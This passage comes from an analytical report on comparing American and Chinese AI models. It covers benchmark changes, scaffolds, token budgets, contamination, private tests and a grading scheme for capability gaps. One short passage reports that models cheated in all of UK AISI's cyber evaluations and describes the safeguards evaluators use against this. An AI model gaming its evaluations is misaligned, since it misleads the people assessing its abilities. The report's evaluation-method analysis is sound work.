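| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | China | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Although the models were the same in both months, GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 doubled from six points to 12, and K2.6 slipped from just above DeepSeek V4 Pro to just below it. The changes in the last column range from −5 to −12, so no single correction would convert April scores into June ones. A trend line through both sets would falsely show AI capabilities declining in both countries.

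The break for K3 is larger. K3 scored 57 on version 4.1, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on version 5.0.1, according to *Kimi*, Artificial Analysis' list of the company's models. The 11-point difference does not measure a decline, because version 5 has mostly new tasks and puts 60 percent of its weight on tests with private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train on. ITHome notes that the gap between the leader and the strongest open-weight model (counting K3.1 Pro) grew from three points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. Open-weight models may have benefited from familiar public questions, as ITHome argues, or they may be worse at the long practical tasks that version 5 emphasizes. Both changes came at once, so the total scores cannot show which explanation is right.

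### Repairing the series

When the tests change, running the old models on the new tests and replacing the whole series ensures that every score on the chart comes from one version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same after the August patch, which changed the models that grade the answers and updated one benchmark, so a reader could follow the trend across the change.

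A larger revision is more work. On version 5, one run at the highest effort setting costs $10.04 per task for Claude Opus 5.5 and $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1, and evaluators have little reason to spend that on models that customers are abandoning. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) explains how an online gallery of model designs handles missing scores. Of the 87 gallery models that had a matching Artificial Analysis page on November 2, only 15 had a total score on version 5.0. Raschka marks the rest as not available, even where an older score exists, and shows the two versions on separate cards.

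K3 itself has one of these gaps. It has two effort settings, low and max, which control how much it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* gives a score of 17 for low on the current index and none for max, and it marks the model as deprecated. The low score can't replace the missing max score, because effort makes a large difference on this version of the index. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 23 points higher at max than at low.

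Anyone with enough hardware could still run the test K3 is missing, since its weights are public. Closed models run only on servers that the developer controls or authorizes, so once a developer withdraws one, outsiders cannot test it on benchmarks created later. The June episode with Fable 5 shows that the top-ranked model can become unavailable within a week of its release. As closed models disappear, past American AI capabilities become harder to remeasure than past Chinese ones, because American AI depends mostly on closed models.

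Evaluators can prepare for a model's withdrawal by running a wide range of hard tests while it is available and saving its full answers, which they can grade again later. Saved answers do not help with new questions, but a statistical scale can still link models through the tests they share. Artificial Analysis published such a scale, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The Progress Index covers the main language models since November 2022, while the Intelligence Index remains the measure of the current frontier.

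Rival models have to be re-run too. CAISI's July 8 assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, a joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI scored the same model at 24 percent and K3 at 32 percent. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by eight points if both scores come from the later assessment, but by 10.6 if GLM-5.2's score comes from the earlier one.

Even within one version of the index, a model's score can depend on its date. One component, worth 15 percent of the index, is a rating based partly on comparing a model's work with that of its rivals, so it shifts as new rivals are added. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* freezes each model's rating on the day the model is added. This keeps the totals stable, but models added months apart are rated against different competitors.

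### Yearly, quarterly or release-triggered snapshots

An annual snapshot costs little and leaves time for careful testing, but the tests may be replaced within a year. Between January and the end of October 2026, the Artificial Analysis index went from version 4 to version 5 through several revisions, so two annual snapshots would share no test version unless someone reran the old tests.

Quarterly snapshots catch more, and fixing the dates in advance stops an evaluator from choosing a moment that suits an argument. But snapshots on June 30 and September 30 would still have missed K3's weeks in third place. The first would have shown the nine-point gap to GLM-5.2, and K3 had already fallen to ninth by the second.

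Testing models as they are released produces results fastest. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, and the first results on K3 came out after seven days. Speed matters when the purpose is to warn people about a new model's abilities, particularly before its weights are public.

However, testing triggered by releases gives a biased record of the gap if only one country's releases trigger it. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) placed the model three points behind the leaders. Ten days later, with GPT-5.5 on the same leaderboard, it was six points behind. Testing only on the days of Chinese releases would record the gap at its narrowest each time. A lag in months has the same bias, since it grows daily until a new Chinese model beats the previous Chinese best.

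The two schedules work well together. Tests run when a model is released give early results, while the trend line uses only the quarterly snapshots, in which the evaluator counts every model from both countries under the same dating rule. A model released between snapshots enters the next one with its score on the current version of the tests. If the tests change between snapshots, the evaluator should run the previous snapshot's leading models on the new version before any of them becomes unavailable.

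## Giving every model the same test

Two models given the same tasks may still not have an equal chance, because the evaluator also decides what software surrounds each model, how much text it may read and write, and which servers it runs on. Any of these can change the score. The people who choose the tasks often have a stake in the result.

### A simulated company network

UK AISI and CAISI used a shared scenario when they jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. They put the model in a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Every model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that language models read and write.) The main score is the average number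 of steps completed.

K3 reached step 17 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 as a group. The best of them did at least that well, so the American lead over K3 was at least 11.5 steps.

K3 completed the whole chain in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts is a small sample, so one success is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, and seven successes with a rate from 35 to 93 percent. These ranges overlap. The average step is a steadier measure because it also counts failed attempts. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If K3's true rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 65 percent of the time.

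UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that the scenario differs from a real network. It has no human defenders or defensive software, models aren't penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers planted a route through it. The two agencies conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The scenario's limits are the same for every model, so the ranking may well be right even if the step counts are weak evidence of how models would perform against real companies. The limits could still distort the gap, because a model gets no credit for avoiding detection. The scenario has no equivalent of the defenses that RAND's missiles had to get past or the repair crews they had to outpace.

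The size of a gap also depends on the length of the task. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested GLM-5.2 on the same network and on 70 short cyber tasks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. It gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks and many short tasks.

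### Forty-one flaws and sixteen milestones

The other half of the joint test was ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Lee and Brumley (2026) objected in *ExploitBench* that earlier cyber benchmarks had a single pass mark, usually crashing the program. They divided the work on each flaw into 16 milestones on five levels, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Software checks every milestone, so no person or AI model has to judge whether an attempt worked.

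The pass mark matters a great deal. Lee and Brumley compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview under the same conditions, and counted the flaws on which each reached a given level in at least one of three attempts:

| Level reached | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 27 | 37 |
| Took full control | 0 | 18 |

The two models would have scored the same on a benchmark that stopped at the first level, and would have looked incomparable on one that scored only full control. Epoch AI describes a real case of this, in which many of the benchmarks first used to compare these two models were close to saturated, meaning that the best models already scored near the maximum. The scores hid a large difference in the ability to write exploits, which showed up once harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench came out.

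The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in the joint test, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, while K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent. The American models took full control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 did so in any. K3 and GLM-5.2 still received different scores because the benchmark gives partial credit for reaching milestones.

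Automated checking helps only if models can't fool the checker. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations (*Updates on AISI's work*). Lee and Brumley base their checks on secret values that change with every run, then search the logs for signs of cheating. Evaluators of any long task need similar safeguards, since a model that cheats more than its rivals would otherwise look more capable.

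### Paid freelance work

Cyber scenarios cover a narrow kind of work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real projects completed by freelancers. AI agents attempt the same projects, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which judges rate its work at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

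In November 2026 Anthropic published a table with scores of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By these figures Anthropic's best model is roughly twice as likely as OpenAI's to match a professional. Anthropic published all three scores and makes two of the models, so an outside run would be more convincing.

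The index suits comparisons between laboratories because readers can understand its unit without knowing about benchmarks. A score of 41 means that about two in five projects were judged as good as a professional's. However, that judgment is partly a matter of taste, whereas ExploitBench uses software to check whether a model reached each milestone.

### The software around the model

An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that passes it tool results, keeps track of the conversation and decides when to stop. Lee and Brumley tested GPT-5.5 in their own scaffold and in Codex, the one that OpenAI builds for its models. They also tried each with automatic reminders, which tell a stalled or quitting model to check its progress and carry on. The benchmark's leaderboard, which Lee and Brumley, in *Real exploitation is a ladder*, published alongside the results, gives these average scores:

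| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Brumley's own | 29% | 68% |
| The same, with reminders | 34% | 69% |
| Codex | 33% | not applicable |
| Codex, with reminders | 41% | not applicable |

The same model, GPT-5.5, scores 12 points higher with the best of these scaffolds than with the worst. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 39 points if both models use the plain scaffold and 28 if each uses its best scaffold in the table. Reminders don't help every model. In Lee and Brumley's paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the middle level on 16 flaws without them and eight with them, partly because more of its attempts ended early with server errors.

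An evaluator has to decide whether "the same test" means the same scaffold for every model or the best scaffold for each. RAND assessed both sides in the same war, with each using its own weapons and methods, which is closer to the second meaning. Using the best scaffold for each model seems right in principle for a scorecard of what each country can do, but it is expensive and favors whichever model the evaluator spends the most time tuning. A single scaffold is cheaper and easier to repeat, and differences in score then come mostly from the models. Lee and Brumley use the uniform scaffold for their headline results and report results from other scaffolds separately.

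Government testers mostly use one scaffold. CAISI runs its agent tests with a standard agent from Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. UK AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of open-weight models, and thinks its results probably understate their maximum ability slightly. If so, some of the gap it measured between open and closed models comes from how the models were tested.

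### What counts as an equal budget

Agents usually do better with more time to work, so an evaluator has to set a limit. A limit in dollars penalizes models from companies that charge more, and a limit in hours penalizes models on slow servers. Lee and Brumley cite a rival benchmark in which some models got about eight times as many turns as others under the same two-hour limit. Lee and Brumley chose a limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. This limit also favors some models, because those that think at length before each step get more out of 300 turns, and the models they tested differed about threefold in how much they wrote per turn.

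CAISI counts tokens, but not all tokens equally:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is what the model writes. Unique input is the new material it reads. Total input also counts everything it rereads, and quickly becomes very large because an agent normally rereads the whole conversation so far at every step.

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, reads 400,000 tokens of new material and, over 80 steps, processes 20 million tokens of input in all. Its weighted total is:

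100,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 592,000

This is within the budget of 1 million that CAISI allows for PortBench but over the 500,000 it allows for SWE-Bench Verified. Re-reading makes up two-thirds of the total despite its tiny weight. A model that works in many short steps therefore uses its budget faster than one that does the same work in a few long steps.

The weights in CAISI's formula are close to the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, but not to DeepSeek's. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini's price for new input was about 17 percent of its price for output, and its price for repeated input was about 2 percent. DeepSeek's were 50 percent and 0.4 percent. The formula weights repeated input, relative to output, about five times as heavily as DeepSeek's prices do.

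The 100 million tokens for the simulated network are probably a plain count. UK AISI estimates that a full run with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.19, or about a cent per million tokens, while DeepSeek's listed price for new input in the spring was $1.74 per million. Even allowing for a price cut, nearly all of the 100 million must be repeated text. For an agent with the same proportions as the one above, 100 million plain tokens would be about 3 million weighted ones. The budget is still generous by CAISI's standards, but far less so than a comparison of 100 million with 1 million suggests.

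Giving every model the same number of tokens also means spending very different amounts of money. The same run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. For the price of one Opus run, a user could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra attempts could help on a task that DeepSeek completes occasionally, but wouldn't help much on one it can't do at all.

According to UK AISI, raising the limit on computing changes how capable agents appear, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the frontier seems to move. Comparisons between models sometimes stay the same, however. When UK AISI raised the limit on its short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. On longer tasks, it is safer to publish a curve of score against tokens used, as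 UK AISI does for the simulated network, so that readers can see whether a model had stopped making progress or ran out of tokens.

### Hosting, precision and safeguards

CAISI runs the Chinese models on its own servers, which avoids sending test questions to a Chinese company and keeps each model's version fixed. CAISI must then set the models up correctly, and a setup mistake would look like a weakness in the model.

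A fair test depends partly on the numerical precision at which each model runs. A model's parameters are numbers, and storing each in eight bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need but may make the model's answers worse. CAISI ran the eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on a 2026 mathematics contest. This check is sensible, but both tests consist of separate questions with short answers, so it might miss a small loss of accuracy that builds up over a 300-message task. Outsiders usually can't find out which precision a closed American model uses, or choose it.

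The American models ran without their filters in both the joint test and CAISI's own test. GLM-5.2 had no filters to switch off, because downloaded weights come without them. CAISI did not remove any model's training to refuse some requests, so refusals could still lower scores on either side. It then separately tested the versions available to the public, recording how many of a possible 300 messages each model completed before the model or its filters stopped the work. Reporting ability and refusal separately keeps readers from mistaking a model that refuses more often for a less capable one.

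### The prompt

The wording of the prompt was the smallest setting, but it had one of the clearest effects on scores. For mathematics tests, Z.ai recommends prompting GLM-5.2 to reply with an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used this prompt, which contains no mathematics, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

This is enough to change the order of the models. On OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 advanced high school problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent with the prompt, just ahead of Opus 4.8 with 97.1 percent. A drop of that size would put GLM-5.2 at roughly 89 to 94 percent without the prompt. The prompt's layout may make the final answer easier for the grading software to find. If so, the drop would reflect formatting rather than mathematical ability. Using the developer's prompt is reasonable as long as every rival also gets a prompt that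 suits it. On tests where all the leading models score above 95 percent, a difference of a few points could come from the prompt alone.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment but 24 in the joint test, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. CAISI's standard error was 0.9. If the joint test's score has a similar error, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3, and a gap of three points or more would arise by chance about one time in 50.

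Neither publication explains the three-point change, but it could come from how the benchmark was run. CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect, tuned the scaffold to match the original closely, and turned the reminders on. If the joint test used the original software, left the reminders off or ran GLM-5.2 on a different server, a change of this size would not be surprising, since reminders alone changed GPT-5.5's score by five points.

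How repeated attempts are combined could also explain it. Epoch AI describes the leaderboard's score as the average share of milestones reached across attempts, whereas the headline counts in Lee and Brumley's paper include every milestone a model reached in any of three attempts. Suppose a model reaches milestones A and B on its first attempt, B and C on its second, and C and D on its third. It averages two of the 16 milestones, or 12.5 percent, but reaches four different ones in total, or 25 percent.

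The higher score also appears in a table that Z.ai published in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this table, which lists GLM-5.2 at 24.4 and K3 at 32.2, the same figures as in the joint test. Z.ai probably copied them, or both tables draw on a common source, so this is unlikely to be an independent measurement.

The discrepancies for the American models are larger. With reminders on, Mythos Preview scores 69 percent on Lee and Brumley's leaderboard and GPT-5.5 scores 34 percent in the same scaffold, a gap of 35 points. In CAISI's version, also with reminders, they score 57.2 and 40.7 percent, a gap less than half as large. Switching off the filters may have helped GPT-5.5 in CAISI's test. Mythos Preview's lower score there is harder to explain, although Epoch AI notes that there was more than one version of that model. A scorecard that took one model's score from each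 source could show a gap of 23 or 28 points, and neither figure would mean much. It is safest to compare only scores that one evaluator produced with one setup.

### Two months or eight

In April 2026, DeepSeek published results in which V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI placed all the models on one statistical scale and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them based on the results. Two of them, PortBench and a semi-private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, were held-out tests, whose tasks are unpublished so that developers can't train on them.

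The scores on the nine benchmarks show where the disagreement comes from.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | held-out | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | held-out | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | public | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | public | 79 | 74 | −5 |
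| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 92 | 97 | +5 |

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the seven public benchmarks but trails badly on both held-out ones. Someone reporting only the bottom five rows could truthfully say that DeepSeek had caught up. DeepSeek could arrive at two months without making up or inflating any scores, just by reporting the kinds of test on which its model did well.

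The obvious suspicion is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's tasks or answers were in the training data. Public questions get copied across the internet, and developers train their models on internet text, so a model can recall an answer that it appears to work out. This can happen even if no one intends to cheat.

The table is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it. The hacking puzzles are public, and V4 Pro trails by 14 points on them too (CAISI estimated its score from a subset of the puzzles). V4 Pro may instead be weaker at harder kinds of work. The benchmarks where it does worst all require long work with tools or unfamiliar reasoning, while those where it does best are mostly exam questions with short answers, and some of these benchmarks are close to saturated. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need public and private versions of the same kind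 of task at the same difficulty.

Software engineering comes closest to such a pair. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI's figures put it behind the older Opus 4.6, by about four points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 18 on the private PortBench. V4 Pro shows the same pattern, with gaps of five and 16. Some doubt remains about the comparison because SWE-Bench Verified tests repairing faults, while PortBench tests rewriting whole programs.

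### Developers' own scores

A developer can also report a result that is accurate but hard to interpret. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported this as a win over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 led the two best American scores in Z.ai's table by less than one point. On ExploitBench, in the same results, it scored 54.4 against 78.0 for Claude Mythos 5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To its credit, Z.ai published both results, but the headline featured the CyberGym win.

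CyberGym has four difficulty levels, which differ in how much information the model gets. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that in the benchmark's own paper, one model in one scaffold went from 3.45 percent at the hardest level to 17.12 percent at the easiest, so a score without its level is almost meaningless. On August 18 the benchmark's public leaderboard still had no entry for GLM-5.3, though it listed the older GLM-5.1 at 68.7 percent, a result Z.ai had submitted using Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. GLM-5.3's score may be accurate, but Z.ai was then the only source for it.

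American developers have a similar problem, but Anthropic measured Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with the benchmark's creators. This is better than a developer grading its own model in private, because the people who know the test best are involved, although the developer still has a say in which benchmarks it agrees to.

The choice of test matters even more because a model's strengths depend on what its developer trained it for. K3 was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' general index in July, but 44 points behind the leading American models on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that this fits the accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which would contain little advanced offensive cyber work because Anthropic's filters block it. The accusation is unproven, and Moonshot might just have put less effort into cyber. Z.ai's results give some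 support to the second explanation. It trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks and reported more than double GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench two months later.

### The trouble with private tests

Held-out tests protect against contamination but make the evaluator hard to check. Z.ai's engineers can't look through PortBench for faulty tasks or check whether it overrepresents programming languages that American models handle better. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips, and a large American lead is easy to present as evidence that the controls work. So a Chinese reader has reason to want more than CAISI's assurance that the test is fair.

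One argument for private tests is that public tests have a worse flaw than private ones, because nobody can tell how much of a score comes from memorized answers. An error in a private test usually affects all the models, though perhaps not equally, while contamination with test questions raises the score of whichever developer was least careful about its training data. This is a good reason to use private tests, but not to trust them without any outside check.

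Private tests are also less private for closed American models than for Chinese ones. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never see the questions. To test closed American models, it has to send the questions to outside servers, where a company could in principle log them and train on them later, even if its terms of service rule this out. One ARC-AGI-2 set is called "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen its tasks. If such leaks happened, they would favor the American models.

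Evaluators can reduce the problem without publishing the questions. They can describe a test in detail, as CAISI said in May 2026 that it planned to do for PortBench, so that critics can at least judge the design. An independent organization can hold the tasks, as the ARC Prize Foundation does for ARC-AGI-2. Other evaluators can also run their own tests on the same models, as they have for GLM-5.2's cyber ability. CAISI tested that ability with public benchmarks and judged the model similar to Opus 4.6. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, used the company's own tests and placed the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with lower reliability. The agreement makes it less likely that CAISI's cyber result is an artifact of the tests it chose, but it does not check PortBench.

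An evaluator can also skew a comparison of models by leaving out results. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese models' ability to spread Communist Party messaging. Committing to a set of benchmarks prevents an evaluator from choosing them selectively within one report, but the set can change between reports. Evaluators should list what they have dropped and explain why.

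### A Chinese-run suite

All of these outside evaluators are American, British or close partners of theirs, and a comparison between countries should also include a Chinese one. SuperCLUE is a suite of tests in Chinese, run by the Chinese group behind the earlier language benchmark CLUE. In *SuperCLUE*, Xu and colleagues (2023) combined open-ended questions and conversations, multiple-choice versions of the same questions, and ratings by users who compared models' answers. They found that accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was not enough to predict which open-ended answers people preferred. This matters for any scorecard that relies on exam-style tests, whether in Chinese or English.

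The language of a test is one of its settings. A Chinese company choosing a model for its staff needs to know how well each one works in Chinese, and an American model that leads in English may lead by less in Chinese, or not at all. But a better result for a Chinese model on SuperCLUE than on CAISI's tests wouldn't show which evaluator was biased, because the two differ in language, tasks and grading. To isolate the effect of language, someone would have to give models the same tasks in both languages, with the same scaffold and budget.

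Even the Chinese-run test by Xu and colleagues relied on an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to grade open-ended answers. They found that its judgments agreed well with people's. GPT-4 was a practical choice in 2023, when it was the strongest model available, but a grader from one of the competing laboratories is as open to challenge as a private test from one of the competing governments. Instead, an American and a Chinese evaluator could each write half of the tasks, keep them hidden until both have run all the models, and then publish everything. Each would have to trust the other not to pass the questions to its own country's companies before the results came out.

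## Scoring each category separately

Once every model has taken the same tests, the evaluator must turn the results into a scorecard by deciding which tests count as evidence of which ability, and how far apart two scores must be before one side is ahead. CAISI's tables for November 2025 and July 2026 contain enough data to try this for the United States and China, though fewer of the cells are reliable than it first appears.

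### Choosing the categories

Evaluators tend to choose categories that match their assignment, so a bank choosing a model for its back office would use different categories from a government agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to assess the abilities of American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign systems, their security weaknesses and any malign influence from using them. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek closely matched that list, covering performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption. Thirteen of its 19 benchmarks measured performance.

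Evaluators also choose where to draw the boundaries between categories. Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on "coding" benchmarks, but CAISI has no coding category. To check the claim, CAISI defined coding as software engineering plus cyber, and found that GLM-5.2 probably was the strongest open-weight model. Writing an attack on a browser is programming, so ExploitBench could count as either software engineering or cyber.

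A category can also keep its name while its contents change. In November 2025, CAISI's "science and knowledge" category contained two broad knowledge exams, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, and the graduate-level science test GPQA. By July 2026, CAISI had dropped the two knowledge exams and added FrontierScience. FrontierScience has both olympiad questions and open-ended research problems, but CAISI ran only the olympiad part, which has short answers. The July science results are therefore weak evidence about which country's models would be more useful in a laboratory.

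### From a gap to a grade

CAISI publishes scores rather than grades, so a scorecard in RAND's style needs a rule for converting scores into grades. The rule has to consider whether a gap could be due to chance separately from how large it is, because a trivial gap can be certain and a large one can be accidental.

CAISI prints a standard error beside each July score, which estimates how much the score would vary by chance if the model took the test again. For a test that a model either passes or fails on each task, with a success rate *p* over *n* attempts, the formula is:

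standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent of the 285 hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive, so the standard error of its score is √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or 2.9 points, the same as CAISI's figure. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 percent, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap between them is 31.2 points, nearly eight times its standard error of √(2.7² + 2.9²), or about 4.0 points. If two models were really equal, chance would produce a gap of two standard errors or more about one time in 20, so two standard errors is a reasonable minimum for treating a gap as real.

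For size, points are a poor unit. Going from 50 to 60 percent and going from 89 to 99 percent are both gains of ten points, but the gain from 89 cuts the failures from 11 in a hundred to one. Odds capture this. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time has odds of 4. Dividing one side's odds by the other's gives an odds ratio. On PortBench, the test of rewriting programs in another language, the best American model scored 80.1 and the best Chinese one 43.8:

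0.801 / 0.199 ≈ 4.03

0.438 / 0.562 ≈ 0.78

4.03 / 0.78 ≈ 5.2

The American model succeeded 1.8 times as often and the Chinese model failed 2.8 times as often, and the product of those ratios is the same 5.2. On FrontierScience the scores were 83.0 and 74.5, which give odds of 4.88 and 2.92 and an odds ratio of only about 1.7.

Putting the two tests together gives a workable set of grades:

- No reading: both sides' best scores are 90 percent or higher, so the test is close to saturated.
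- Parity: the gap is under two standard errors, or the odds ratio is under 1.5.
- Advantage: the gap is at least two standard errors, and the odds ratio is between 1.5 and 3.
- Large advantage: the gap is at least two standard errors, and the odds ratio is 3 or more.

The cutoffs are conventions, and others could reasonably choose different ones. The threefold cutoff matches a unit CAISI uses, since 200 points on the overall capability chart in its May 2026 evaluation represents a threefold change in the odds of solving a task. The cutoff of 1.5, roughly the difference between 50 and 60 percent, has no such support.

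These grades mean less than RAND's because a RAND grade shows whether a side could achieve its objectives in time, while an odds ratio doesn't measure success against any objective. Where a test has a clear endpoint, it is also worth reporting how often each model reaches it. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the leading American models took full control of the browser component about half the time and Kimi K3 never did, which is more useful for a network defender to know than any odds ratio.

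### Partial credit

Odds make strict sense only when each task is scored as a pass or a fail, but CAISI gives partial credit on PortBench and ExploitBench. It scores PortBench by the share of hidden checks that the rewritten program passes, and ExploitBench by the share of milestones a model reaches.

Suppose one model rewrites ten programs and each passes 80 percent of its checks, while another gets eight programs completely right and two completely wrong. Both score 80 percent, which gives odds of 4. Those odds describe the second model's record fairly well, since it finished four programs for each failure, but the first model hasn't finished any. The odds ratios of about 5 on both tests are therefore only illustrative. They indicate a large gap, but the exact number isn't reliable.

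CAISI describes its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, in two ways. Its November table gives the share of tasks solved, but its July report describes the score as the share of test cases passed, which sounds like partial credit. The July description is probably loose wording, because the standard errors in that report fit pass-or-fail scoring almost exactly. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a score of 75.3 percent on 489 tasks should have a standard error of 1.95 points, and CAISI gives 2.0.

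### The United States and China in July 2026

The table lists the best American and the best Chinese score on each of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's July report. The fifth column shows the gap between the two scores divided by its standard error.

| Category | Benchmark | Best US | Best Chinese | Gap in standard errors | Odds ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench (partial credit) | 57.2 | 21.4 | 25 | 4.9 | Large US advantage |
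| Cyber | CTF-Archive | 70.5 | 39.3 | 7.9 | 3.7 | Large US advantage |
| Software | PortBench (partial credit) | 80.1 | 43.8 | 6.1 | 5.2 | Large US advantage |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 89.6 | 75.3 | 5.9 | 2.8 | US advantage |
| Science | FrontierScience | 83.0 | 74.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | US advantage, barely |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 95.5 | 91.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | No reading |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.8 | undefined | No reading |
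| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | No reading |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | No reading |

The American lead is large in cyber, somewhere between clear and large in software, marginal in science and unmeasured in mathematics. Raising the upper cutoff from 3 to 4 would change CTF-Archive's rating from a large advantage to a plain advantage, and raising it to 5 would leave PortBench as the only benchmark rated a large advantage.

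The grade for FrontierScience could easily have gone the other way, because its gap of 8.5 points clears the two-error bar by only 0.3 points. The American score is the best of three models and the Chinese score the best of two, and taking the best of several noisy scores favors the country with more models. If the models within each country were equally good, the top American score would be about 2.4 points above its true level and the top Chinese score about 1.7, a difference larger than 0.3. However, all the models answered the same questions, and if they tend to miss the same ones, the true error of the gap is smaller than the formula gives. The United States is probably slightly ahead on olympiad science, but this test can't confirm it.

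Two of the five usable grades also depend on Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview. With only publicly available models, the odds ratio on ExploitBench falls from 4.9 to 2.5, which is a plain advantage. On FrontierScience it falls to 1.3, and the gap drops to 1.2 standard errors, which is parity.

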